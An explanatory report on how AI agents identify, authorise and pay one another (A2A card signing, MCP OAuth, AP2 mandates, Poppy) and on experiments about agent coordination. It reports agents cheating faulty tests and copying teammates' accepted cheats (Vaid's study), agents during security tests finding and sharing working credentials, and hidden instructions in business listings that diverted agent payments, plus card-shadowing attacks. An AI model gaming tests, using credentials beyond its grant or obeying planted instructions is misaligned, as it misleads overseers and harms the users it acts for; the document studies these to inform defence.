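FIPA's standards did little to settle how an agent proves whom it acts for. In 1998 FIPA published a specification for managing agent security, but it later declared the document obsolete. FIPA-ACL messages have a "sender" field but no signature field, so unless the transport adds protection, any program can put another agent's name, such as "plumber-b", in the "sender" field.

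### Signed Agent Cards

An A2A client reads the remote agent's card to learn where to send work, so attackers have a reason to forge cards. Ghumare relays a warning from the security company Palo Alto Networks about "shadowing", in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. A household that used a shadow of B's card would send its deposit to the attacker.

Version 0.3 of A2A added a field for signatures, and version 1.0 fixed the procedure:

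1. B's software rewrites the card in a standard form, with the fields in a set order and no optional spaces, so that identical cards always produce identical text.
2. It signs that text with B's private key and attaches the signature, along with a label for the key and a web address where clients can find the matching public key.
3. The household's assistant downloads the card, sets the signature aside and puts the rest into the same standard form.
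4. It fetches the public key and checks the signature. If anyone has changed even one character of the address, the check fails.

An impostor can write a new card, sign it with a new key and link to that key, and the card will pass the signature check. The assistant therefore also has to establish that the key belongs to B, perhaps by confirming that it comes from the domain printed on B's last invoice. Ghumare stresses that checking a signature and deciding whether to trust the organisation behind it are separate steps. A signature also doesn't make the card's text safe to read, since an owner can sign a card that contains hostile instructions.

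A signed card can therefore establish the identity of B's agent and tie it to B. B still has to find out who is asking for the repair, so the card also lists the login methods that B's agent accepts, usually including OAuth.

### OAuth: access without a password

The simplest way for an agent to use someone's account is to sign in with that person's password. The company that runs the account then sees an ordinary human login, and its logs attribute whatever the agent does to the customer, as Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) explains. This is impersonation, whereas delegation keeps the person and the agent separate in the record.

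OAuth is the usual standard for delegation. Suppose the assistant needs to find out from the homeowner's online calendar who can open the door on Thursday, and the calendar company offers access through an MCP server. Zuplo's *OAuth 2.1 authentication for MCP servers* sets out the exchange under the July 2026 version of MCP, which goes roughly like this:

1. The assistant asks for the calendar without any credentials. The server refuses, and its reply points to a document that names an authorisation server, the service that grants access.
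2. The assistant obtains an ID for itself, invents a secret and calculates a code from it.
3. It opens the authorisation server's page in a browser and sends along the code, but not the secret. The homeowner signs in there and agrees to let the assistant read the calendar.
4. The browser brings back a one-time code. The assistant exchanges this, together with the secret, for an access token, a string that stands for the permission.
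5. The assistant attaches the token to its next request. The calendar server checks that the token was meant for it, and answers.

The password goes only to the authorisation server. Someone who intercepts the one-time code can't use it without the secret, and a dishonest server can't use a token issued for it to access another server. However, MCP leaves all of this optional, so a server may still accept something weaker.

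Secrets can also leak through the language model. Until late 2025, an MCP server that needed the user's permission for another service could send a sign-in link only through the client, where the model might see sensitive data. TechTarget's *MCP OAuth update adds security for personalized AI* reports on the fix, which opens the link outside the model's view. According to notes from a meeting of MCP's developers, one drawback is that servers able to send people arbitrary links might use them for phishing.

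OAuth permissions are also often broad. Permission to read the calendar covers the homeowner's medical appointments as well as Thursday morning. An add-on called Rich Authorization Requests lets an agent ask for one action on one item, such as moving one booking. Biometric Update recommends recording such a permission with the agent, the account, the item and the single action, and letting it expire if nobody uses it. The person's approval should also require something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a physical key, because otherwise the agent could approve any request itself.

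### A signed mandate for the deposit

Payments involve more parties. The Agentic AI Foundation says the merchant has to know which agent is asking, the payment provider wants proof that the user agreed, and the agent needs a way to pay without seeing the card number. According to AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, today's payment systems assume that a person is operating a trusted screen, so they have no secure way to check an agent's authority.

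Google introduced AP2 in September 2025. The protocol relies on signed mandates. In that first version, if the homeowner has the phone in hand, B's deposit would go through like this:

1. B's side signs an offer: $40 now, towards Thursday's repair.
2. The phone displays the offer. The homeowner approves it, and the phone signs it with a key stored on the device. This makes a "cart mandate", a name that comes from online shopping.
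3. The assistant gets a payment token from the company that holds the homeowner's card details, so the card number stays there.
4. A "payment mandate" goes to the bank and the card network, to show them that an agent took part and whether the homeowner was present.

If the homeowner will be in a meeting, they can sign an "intent mandate" beforehand that allows, for example, a deposit of up to $50 to a plumber for the kitchen leak, to be paid before noon on Monday. The assistant can then pay B's $40 deposit without asking again.

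A cart mandate is stronger approval than an intent mandate because it fixes the exact terms. If B tries to take $60, the signed record shows that the homeowner never agreed to it. An intent mandate leaves the assistant to judge whether B's offer is the kind the homeowner had in mind. The assistant might accept a deposit that is under $50 but that B keeps even if the van never arrives, which the homeowner may not have wanted.

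Both mandates are evidence of authority, but they don't show whether B came on Thursday. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson points out that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents now comes from credit card rules. A household that pays B some other way may have less protection.

### The Personal Agent Protocol

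On 6 October 2026 Meta and Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy". It deals with one person's agent visiting one company, which is close to the household's position with B. The choice until now, according to the Personal Agent Protocol website, has been all or nothing: a company blocks the agent, or the agent signs in as the customer and can do anything the customer can. Poppy put three levels in between:

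| Access | What the homeowner does | What the assistant could do at B's site |
|---|---|---|
| Guest | Nothing | Ask whether B repairs leaks |
| Read-only | Signs in and allows viewing | Look up Thursday's booking |
| Write | Signs in and allows changes | Move or cancel the booking |

The assistant starts by reading a file called `poppy.json` at a fixed path on B's website. The file names B's sign-in server, and the assistant checks that the server lists B's domain in return. The homeowner then normally signs in on B's page through OAuth. A company can also let the assistant sign in with the customer's email and password. This may suit companies with older systems, but it gives the assistant the customer's password, which OAuth was designed to prevent.

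Sierra named Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart as launch partners. There was no published specification yet, and The Paypers listed more detailed permissions, push notifications and payments as possible additions. Version 0.1 appeared three days later. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI, Visa and 33 others had joined as design partners. poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, noted that the announcements did not name Anthropic, Google or Amazon. Amazon had blocked Meta's personal agent, Muse, from its shop in September.

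The protocol then developed quickly. Lane (2026), in *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms*, counts four drafts in a month, and Sierra's *Bret Taylor*, a list of its co-founder's posts, dates version 1.0 to 13 November. Park (2026), in *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*, reports that companies can now define their own permissions and mark which ones allow irreversible changes. B could therefore let an assistant move a booking but not cancel it. The drawback is that every company words its permissions differently, and the assistant's model has to interpret them.

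Push notifications, signed approvals and payments tied to an approval were still on the roadmap. Without signed approvals, a sign-in shows B that the homeowner allows changes to bookings, but not that the homeowner wanted this particular change. The speed also caused compatibility problems. On 17 November Park looked at the files of three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury, and all four followed version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0.

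It also matters who enforces a limit. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse users can restrict a permission to one task, service, transaction or period, and that a component called Sentinel allows, blocks or refers each action. Walmart enforces its limits itself. Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta’s Muse shop its shelves* describes separate profiles for agents within a customer's account, with a spending limit such as $50 or $100 and an off switch. Walmart's limit should hold even if the agent malfunctions, but it applies only at Walmart. Sentinel can apply the homeowner's rules at every shop, but each shop has to rely on Meta's assurance that Sentinel works.

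### When the plumber's agent hires another

Suppose B discovers that the repair needs a $60 valve. If B buys the valve on its own account, the supplier has to check only B's authority, and nothing from the household needs to go any further. This is the safer arrangement. But suppose the supplier will charge the household directly and deliver to the house. B's agent is then hiring the supplier's agent with authority that began with the homeowner, and each agent should get less of it than the one before:

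| Agent | What it may do | Spending limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household's assistant | Arrange the repair of the leak | $300 | Friday |
| B's agent | Order parts for this repair | $80 | Thursday |
| Supplier's agent | Deliver one valve and charge for it | $60 | Wednesday |

Signed mandates can carry these limits. The homeowner uses a key to sign a mandate for the assistant, the assistant signs a narrower one for B's agent, and B's agent signs one for the supplier's agent. The supplier's agent receives the whole chain and checks every signature. It also confirms that each later signer is the agent named in the previous mandate, and compares the limits and dates. If B's agent had written $400 into the last mandate, the supplier's agent would see that B's agent could authorize only $80.

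Baur (2026) proposes a design of this sort in an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which carries no IETF endorsement. Baur Software describes the same scheme, in which every chain starts from a key on the person's own device and every mandate is more restrictive than its parent.

Narrowing at each step does not limit total spending, though. If the assistant gave each of the three plumbers' agents a mandate for $200, each mandate would be within the $300 limit, but together the agents could spend $600, so somebody has to keep a running count. Limits written in prose are also harder for software to compare than dollar amounts, because readers can disagree about whether, for example, a new tap is a "part for this repair".

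Every agent on the route could also read a credential sent back through the chain, which is why, as Ghumare explains, the approval for a paused A2A task takes a separate channel. B's agent also should not assume that permission to cut the cabinet on Thursday covers its next request.

### Why rights are hard to take back

Now suppose the homeowner's brother fixes the leak on Tuesday, and the homeowner withdraws the assistant's authority. The supplier's agent already has a chain of valid signatures that it can check without contacting anyone, so nothing prompts it to find out about the withdrawal. The household can't easily warn the supplier's agent either, because A2A agents don't reveal whom they hire, and the household may not know there is a supplier.

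One remedy is for the supplier's agent to check a list of cancelled mandates before it acts. Whoever runs the list must then keep it available at all times and, depending on how the checks work, may learn about every purchase the household makes.

Another approach is to issue short-lived permissions and renew them while the work continues. From Monday at 9 a.m. to Thursday at noon, each agent would need 75 one-hour permissions or 900 five-minute ones. After withdrawal, a permission would then remain valid for at most an hour or five minutes, respectively. In a chain of agents, this limit holds only if no permission can outlast the one it came from. Otherwise, the assistant could issue a new one-hour permission to B's agent just before its own expired, B's agent could do the same for the supplier's agent, and the last permission could end nearly three hours after the withdrawal.

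No method of withdrawing permission undoes what an agent has already done. If the household withdraws permission when the valve is already on the van, the purchase has happened, and whether the household still owes $60 depends on what the parties promised one another.

Permissions also outlast the agents that held them. In Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, John Fiske of the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, lists identities that remain after an agent has gone, unused credentials that still work, and agents whose abilities grow while their access stays the same. His example is an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents during security tests. Some agents found working credentials and shared them, and about 700 then took part. Poppy adds to the problem in a small way, because a sign-in gives an agent access until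 the user or the company revokes it, and few homeowners will remember to do that for a plumber they used once.

### The IETF's audit proposal

A right can't always be withdrawn in time, but a record can show afterwards who used it. In November 2026 the IETF held a "birds of a feather" session in San Francisco on a proposal called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability, or AUDIT. The IETF uses these sessions to find out whether a subject deserves a working group, so AUDIT was still some way from being a standard.

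The IETF agenda ruled out presentations of particular solutions and gave half an hour to open discussion of the scope and a draft charter. It listed three uses: an individual's agent, a business setting up cloud services, and auditing the audio and text that form an agent's context. Mirja Kühlewind's opening talk was to cover logging versus auditing, and privacy.

In the case of the leak, logs alone may not be enough. B's agent logs an order for a valve, and the supplier's agent logs a delivery. To trace the charge back to the homeowner, an auditor needs to match the two entries, find the permission behind them and be sure neither firm has edited its records. But the linked records would also show when the homeowner is away and what work is being done on the house.

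Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, raised that concern after the meeting, asking why anyone wants to identify agents and what it means for the people behind them. For the leak, the supplier needs proof that somebody has authorised $60, which doesn't require the homeowner's name, but an investigator of a fraudulent charge needs to reach a person. A system could satisfy both by keeping the name sealed until there is a dispute, if the parties could agree on who may unseal it.

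### What NIST heard

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents. NIST (2026) asked how organisations were using agents, what new problems agents brought and which standards applied, with comments due by 2 April. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity program, told a conference that about 650 responses arrived by email, most with dozens of pages attached. More respondents wanted to extend existing standards than to start afresh.

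NIST drew on the comments for an August post that, according to Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*, named four bad habits: sharing credentials with agents, relying on tokens that never change, granting overly broad access and asking people for too many approvals. The first three are old problems that agents make worse. The fourth is awkward because human approval is the usual safeguard against the others, and people who get a stream of requests start to approve them by reflex. Meta's executives also acknowledged this risk when they launched Muse. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* reports that NIST pointed to a "flight plan", a range of actions that the person approves in advance and the agent may not go beyond. The homeowner's terms, $300 and Friday, would be a simple flight plan.

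*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, October 2026) sets out ten principles for NIST. Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should intervene when the stakes rise. The agent's permissions should not depend on what it decides to try, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

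NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't meet all ten. Households are further from meeting them than businesses are. @IT notes that a company can issue identities to its own agents with existing tools, but that there is no settled way for a service to tell a consumer from an agent. Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells face checks and so has an interest in the answer, argues that a password or passkey alone can't show which of the two gave an approval. If the assistant could unlock the homeowner's key, B's agent couldn't tell from the key alone which of them had approved the $40 deposit.

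## What experiments show about protocols and coordination

Agents can identify one another, have valid permissions and exchange well-formed messages, and still do the work badly. Few researchers have measured how much the choice of protocol affects the result. In direct comparisons so far, much of the difference seems to come from the software around the protocol. Larger effects appear when many agents trade, read the same records or compete for the same places.

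### One workflow, built twice

*A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the same four-agent system, one built with each protocol. The system turns a plain-English description, such as one of a library with books and authors, into a formal model from which other tools can generate code. One agent coordinates, a second writes the model, a third checks its syntax and a fourth checks it against the description. If a check fails, the coordinator sends the errors to the second agent, which tries again. The second and fourth agents used the open language model Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, and the team ran 30 prompts to validate the two versions.

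| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,255 | 1,898 |
| Coordination features used | 4 | 10 |
| Stages in one delegation | 2 | 6 |

In the MCP version, each agent is a server with a single tool, so delegating work takes a connection and a tool call. In the A2A version, delegating work involves finding the agent, creating a task, sending a message, following the task's state, passing on the artifact and handling completion.

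Some of those extra stages come from A2A, and others from how the team used it. The A2A program streamed status updates and tracked each job as a task, although A2A also lets an agent reply with a plain message. The 51% increase in code therefore partly reflects these extra features, and line counts also depend on the programmers and the software kits. Predoaia and colleagues present their work as an experience report and did not compare speed or success rates.

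The workflow also suited MCP, because its order was fixed and no agent stopped to ask a question. Across seven requirements, the only difference the team found was that A2A has built-in support for such questions and MCP does not. They based this on the specifications, and it seems to understate MCP's abilities, since its servers could already ask a question during a call. MCP's optional Tasks extension narrows the gap further. The study supports using MCP for short jobs with fixed steps, but it is weak evidence about a repair that takes days and may change in that time.

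### Four protocols on the same tasks

Du, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ProtocolBench*, compared A2A, IBM's ACP, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and Agora. They kept the model (Qwen2.5-VL-72B), the prompts and the workflow the same, and changed only the communication software. Three of their four tests produced these results:

| Test | A2A | ACP | ANP | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents: average number of successes | 9.29 | 5.25 | 7.28 | 6.27 |
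| Queue of 1,000 questions: average seconds per answer | 9.70 | 9.66 | 11.36 | 13.14 |
| Repeated crashes: share of the earlier answer rate kept | 98.9% | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.3% |

The details make it hard to credit the A2A protocol for what looks like the best all-round performance. For the queue test, Du and colleagues also measured the time spent converting messages into and out of each protocol's format. With four workers, conversion took 0.13 milliseconds per message for ACP and 4 milliseconds for Agora. That difference is about a thousandth of the 3.5-second gap between the two protocols.

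They attribute the rest to features such as ANP's encrypted sessions and Agora's step of choosing a routine. But everything ran on one machine, where such steps should not normally take seconds. ANP's answers also took from 0.24 to 50 seconds, while A2A's took from 7 to 15. The same model answered the same questions, so the set-ups probably differed in how they handled the queue or errors.

The crash test gives a clearer sign of how much the surrounding software matters. Eight agents passed questions around a ring, and every two minutes the researchers shut down three of the agents. Recovery took 8.00 seconds with A2A, ANP and Agora, and 8.05 with ACP. Du and colleagues then tried a router, a program that picks a protocol for each job. It picked A2A for this test, and recovery took 6.55 seconds. Changing the software around A2A therefore cut recovery time by 1.45 seconds, about 30 times the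 largest difference between protocols.

A2A kept more of its earlier answer rate after the crashes. Du and colleagues suggest that its agents restarted easily because they stored little between requests. But the researchers write in the main text that each protocol kept its own way of retrying failed messages, and in an appendix that they turned those off and handled recovery in a shared layer. If the appendix is right, the test did not compare the protocols' own recovery methods.

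In the fourth test, on security, ANP and Agora passed all five checks, while A2A and ACP failed the two on weak encryption settings and eavesdropping. But the team had set up Agora with strict encryption, so its result partly reflects that choice.

Testing two independent implementations of each protocol would be one way to separate the protocol's effect from that of its software. Du and colleagues describe such a test as planned. Until someone reports one, nobody can reliably estimate how much of the difference in results comes from the protocols themselves. Their effect on speed is probably small, because the model takes most of the time. A developer would do better to choose a protocol for its features than for its rank in this table, which used an A2A kit from before version 1.0.

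### The first offer in a simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) built a simulated market in which customers' agents deal with businesses' agents. The businesses sell Mexican food in one version and contractors' services in the other. The contractor version is close to the household's situation. Using the market's own simple protocol, a customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives priced proposals and pays for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the team ran each experiment five times.

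A purchase counted as a success only if it met all the customer's requirements. The customer's gain was then

*gain* = *value of having the need met* − *price*

An agent that bought the wrong thing lost the full price. When given the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents brought customers' total gain close to the best possible. Gains were lower when agents had to search by keyword. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced the total gain by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

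The agents also strongly favored the first proposal to arrive. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In the leak example, C could beat A's cheaper bid just by answering first, as it could in Smith's contract net if the manager awarded the contract early.

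The size of the harm is less certain. The experiment used three identical businesses to test whether the order of search results mattered. If the competing proposals were also identical, taking the first one did not harm the customer.

As a simple remedy, ordinary code in the household's assistant could hold every offer until a deadline, as FIPA's contract net does, then shuffle the offers and show them to the model together. In the search-order test, the stronger models showed little preference for any position in the list, which suggests this could work.

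Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put false claims and hidden instructions in their descriptions. Some of these attacks diverted every payment made by GPT-4o and two small open models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

Work from 2026 suggests that order effects persist in varying forms. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that AI shoppers strongly favour options that come first. In *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, a model must overcome the first-proposal effect before its preferences can be measured. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer in a market pulled later opening offers towards it, even those from the other side of the market. These studies used different set-ups, so they don't show whether newer models would still take the first proposal in Magentic's market.

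### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Connections between agents can spread bad conduct as well as information. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code always failed, so agents could pass only by writing code just to get past it. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task.

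Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared file of one another's earlier code, in which anything that passed the tests was marked as accepted. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The file may have had this effect by showing agents how to cheat or by suggesting that cheating was allowed. Vaid's results support both explanations. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. When agents also read a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, 68% still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code also cheated.

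The effect of a warning also depended on timing. When an honest teammate posted a warning about the faulty test and the cheat had no label, 20% of agents cheated. When the file already listed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after the same warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

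These findings have limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, all the tasks were programming problems, and one model accounted for about 80% of the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another team had found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than a GPT model, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up. The habit also didn't always last, since all 3,055 agents followed the rules when the networks moved on to a second problem.

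The agents shared a file instead of using A2A. Under A2A, a client normally sees only the tasks it started, so plumber A's agent wouldn't see how plumber B's agent does its work. The risk is greater in a company whose agents all read and add to one record. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see. In A2A, the agent that did the work applies the "completed" label, so the label offers no such protection.

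### A hundred assistants and five clinics

Agents can also do badly as a group when all of them are honest and every message is accurate. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. On one morning, 100 people in a town ask their assistants to find a doctor. The town has five clinics, which post waits of 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 minutes, and each clinic sees one patient every six minutes. If *w* is the posted wait, the *k*th new patient at a clinic waits

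*w* + 6(*k* − 1) minutes

All 100 assistants read the list at the same moment and choose the shortest wait, so they all send their patients to the first clinic. The first patient waits 12 minutes and the last waits 606, just over ten hours, while the other four clinics get no new patients. Each assistant chooses sensibly from accurate information, but its messages with the clinics contain nothing about what the other 99 assistants are about to do.

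Here is how other arrangements compare:

| How the assistants choose | New patients at each clinic | Average wait (minutes) | Longest wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the shortest posted wait | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 309 | 606 |
| A directory updates the waits once, after 50 bookings | 50, 50, 0, 0, 0 | 162 | 312 |
| Everyone picks a clinic at random | About 20 each | 83 | About 170 |
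| A directory updates the waits after every booking | 22, 21, 20, 19, 18 | 81 | 138 |
| One contract-net manager assigns all the places | 22, 21, 20, 19, 18 | 81 | 138 |

A shared directory that reports load works well only if it records each booking before the next assistant checks it. If it falls 50 bookings behind, the average wait doubles. Choosing at random, without using the posted waits, gives an average wait only about three minutes longer than the best arrangement.

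The contract-net manager collects all 100 requests, asks the clinics to bid their free places and awards the earliest ones. On average, this takes no longer than using the up-to-date directory, and the manager can also put urgent cases first. But everyone has to use the same manager, and if it fails, nobody gets a place.

Giving each assistant its own contract net would not solve the problem. Suppose all the clinics reserve a place for each caller and answer the 100 calls in the same order. The first clinic's offer will be six minutes better than the second's for every assistant, and all 100 will still choose the first clinic.

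### Experiments with crowds of agents

Several teams have tested parts of this example with real models. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents based on GPT-5.4 mini choose between two roads each day. If *n* of the *N* drivers took a road, the trip took 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes. An equal split gives everyone 60 minutes, and independent coin flips would average 60.8. All the agents knew their own recent travel times, and the researchers varied what else they were told:

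| Shared information | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96 |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | 71 |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 |
| The same tip, plus a warning that others may switch to that road | 95 |

Without a shared report, nearly all the agents switched roads every day and met the same crowd on the other road. With the warning, about 96% stayed on one road because they expected the other to fill up. At a typical split of 47 to 3, an agent that switched alone would have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26, but few switched. All the agents did worse than they would have by choosing roads with coin flips.

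The size of the effect varied by model. Adding the warning added only about three minutes for groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents and five for groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash agents. A newer model was not necessarily better, since GPT-6 Luna on its default setting averaged 92 minutes with the tip alone.

Groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes, with or without the warning, perhaps because some regularly followed the reports and others did the opposite. When 15 agents shared the roads with five people, the people learned to take the road the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80, so people who relied on such agents would have been worse off than those who chose for themselves.

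Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, found a similar problem in groups of only three or four agents sharing a limited resource. Smaller models asked for too much in 53.8% of rounds and larger ones in 72.5%, whereas agents choosing at random with suitable odds would have done so in about 26% to 31%. Most of the models are old, and the comparison by size did not control for every other difference between them.

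Similar training may be part of the reason. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models kept giving similar answers even when the game rewarded different ones, while people managed to vary theirs. Asking the models to choose at random may not fix this, since *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) reports that shared inputs interfere with random choice. An assistant could avoid that problem by using ordinary code to draw the random number.

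The closest test of the clinic example is a freight simulation in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), also by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari. Each of 50 agents had a load to ship every day for 30 days and ranked three of 20 trucking companies. The platform offered each load to the agent's first choice, then to the second and third if the first was full. On the first day, 14 to 37 of the 50 agents ranked the same company first, depending on the run.

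The researchers then displayed each company's remaining capacity and updated it during the day, much like the directory that counts every booking. With this change, the top three companies' share of recent first choices at the end of the month fell from 46% to 29%. The shippers' average gain per load roughly doubled, mainly because fewer loads went undelivered. Mixing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had no clear effect, because all three tended to favor the same company on the first day. Shuffling the list made no clear difference either, so a company's position may matter less when agents can compare prices and ratings side by side.

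Load reports may not always be enough to get agents to use available capacity. As its title indicates, *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes this failure.

The freight platform also rationed places, since a full company could not accept another load. Even without the live capacity display, choices spread out over the first week as full companies turned loads away and raised their prices. But this adjustment raised the average price shippers paid from 0.53 to 0.96 in the simulation's units. The platform still offered loads one at a time, and none of these experiments tested a manager that collects all the requests before it assigns any places, so the last row of the clinic table is supported only by arithmetic.

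## Why the early standards saw little use, and how far the new ones have spread

Crowding and copied cheats become problems only when many agents are in contact, and the early standards never connected that many. Researchers built many systems with KQML and FIPA-ACL, but few companies used either language to deal with another company's agents. MCP and A2A already have many more users, but it is less clear how much of that use is between agents with different owners, which is what A2A is for.

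### What became of KQML and FIPA

KQML spread as a family of dialects. Singh complained in 1998 that agents from different vendors, and even different research projects, couldn't communicate. Labrou and colleagues defended the language but accepted that its versions didn't work together. They put this down to a lack of motive to make them compatible.

FIPA did better on the technical side. JADE, a free Java toolkit from Telecom Italia's research laboratory, gave developers ready-made versions of FIPA's messages, directories and conversation patterns, and became the best-known FIPA platform. Platforms from different developers exchanged messages at FIPA's trials in Seoul in 1999 and London in 2001. But a team that built its whole system in JADE had little use for communication between platforms, because it had usually written both the sending and receiving agents.

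Agentcities was the most ambitious attempt to go further. From 2001, partly with European Union money, research groups in many countries linked their FIPA platforms into a public test network. It had agents for restaurants, hotels and cinemas, so that an assistant in one city could plan an evening using services that ran in another. Most of these agents were laboratory demonstrations, and no restaurant depended on them for customers. The network faded when the project funding ended.

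In *Application Impact of Multi-Agent Systems and Technologies* (2014), Jörg Müller and Klaus Fischer made the fullest count of multi-agent applications that reached practice. They collected 152 and concluded that the technology had succeeded mainly in niche markets. Although that total is respectable for a research field, it is tiny for a communication standard. It also overstates the use of FIPA, because they included applications regardless of which language the agents used.

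Agent protocols did find use in some niches, though. At a DaimlerChrysler engine plant in Stuttgart, an agent for each workpiece took bids from the machines, much as in Smith's contract net. In 2007, a working group of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, recommended FIPA's standards to people building agents for power systems. Unlike a household looking for a plumber, a factory or grid operator usually owns all the agents involved, or at least decides who may connect one.

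### Six explanations

Labrou and colleagues pointed out that most programmers ignored FIPA's formal definitions, so the definitions probably didn't put many of them off. Singh and the other critics of the definitions, by contrast, blamed the low use of FIPA's standards on semantics that nobody could check.

Yuan and colleagues point instead to the work of writing ontologies by hand. A third explanation is the size of FIPA's specifications, but the compulsory part was small and JADE supplied most of the rest for free.

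Web services offered an easier way to connect companies. From 2000, Microsoft, IBM and others promoted standards that let one firm's program call another's over the web, and many developers later settled for plain HTTP requests. A shop could check a supplier's stock without either side using an agent. Some agent researchers followed the market, including Paolucci and colleagues, who turned to describing web services. A programmer still had to set up each connection, which was work that agents were supposed to save, but a firm with five suppliers could accept that.

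The remaining two explanations concern demand. Perhaps hardly any firm had an agent that needed to deal with unfamiliar agents, which would fit the lack of motive that Labrou and colleagues saw among KQML's users. Or perhaps the agents were too weak to be worth delegating to. In 2002, a program couldn't turn "water under the sink" into a booking unless a programmer had anticipated the request. The timing fits this explanation, since research peaked in 2003 and interest returned only when language models could handle loosely worded requests.

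These explanations overlap. For instance, firms have little reason to publish a weak agent. But the explanations lead to different predictions about the new protocols, because only some of the obstacles have gone.

### A2A's supporters and its users

A2A's main strength is its number of endorsements. The Linux Foundation counted more than 50 supporting organisations in April 2025 and more than 150 a year later, among them Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cisco, IBM, Salesforce and SAP. A company commits to very little by joining such a list, and it can also back several rivals. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) found so many agent protocols that three share the initials ACP. David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Branscombe that organisations were in a "land grab". *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) compared partner announcements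 with public data on downloads and programming activity from 19 November, and found that the most heavily announced specifications were often not the most widely used. Edwards has a commercial interest, as he runs two companies that sell identity technology for agents, but the finding is not surprising.

A2A is also widely available. Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms all support it. According to *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026), so do popular toolkits for building agents, such as LangGraph and CrewAI. Developers can therefore switch A2A on with little effort, but its availability doesn't show how many have done so.

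Downloads are a slightly better measure of use. In August 2026, pepy.tech's download statistics page, *a2a-sdk*, listed 14.7 million downloads of the Python kit in 30 days and 59.6 million in total. About a quarter of all downloads had come in one month, which shows rapid growth. But the figures include automated builds, so a single team's test server that reinstalls the kit 50 times a day adds 1,500 downloads a month. Version 0.3.26, which uses the message format that version 1.0 replaced, accounted for 31% of downloads in the last quarter, more than any other version.

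The best evidence of real use comes from phones. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant built into HarmonyOS, and the agents inside apps. Celia can use an app's agent to carry out a long task, operate the app or get recommendations. Tencent's messaging app WeChat is among the first large apps to connect with phone makers' assistants this way. Users can ask the assistant to send a message or start a video call, and each request needs two authorisations.

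This is stronger evidence of adoption than a logo in a press release, because it involves agents from different companies and ordinary consumers. But Celia and WeChat run on the same phone, and the owner of the operating system chose the protocol, so this isn't a case of unrelated agents working together.

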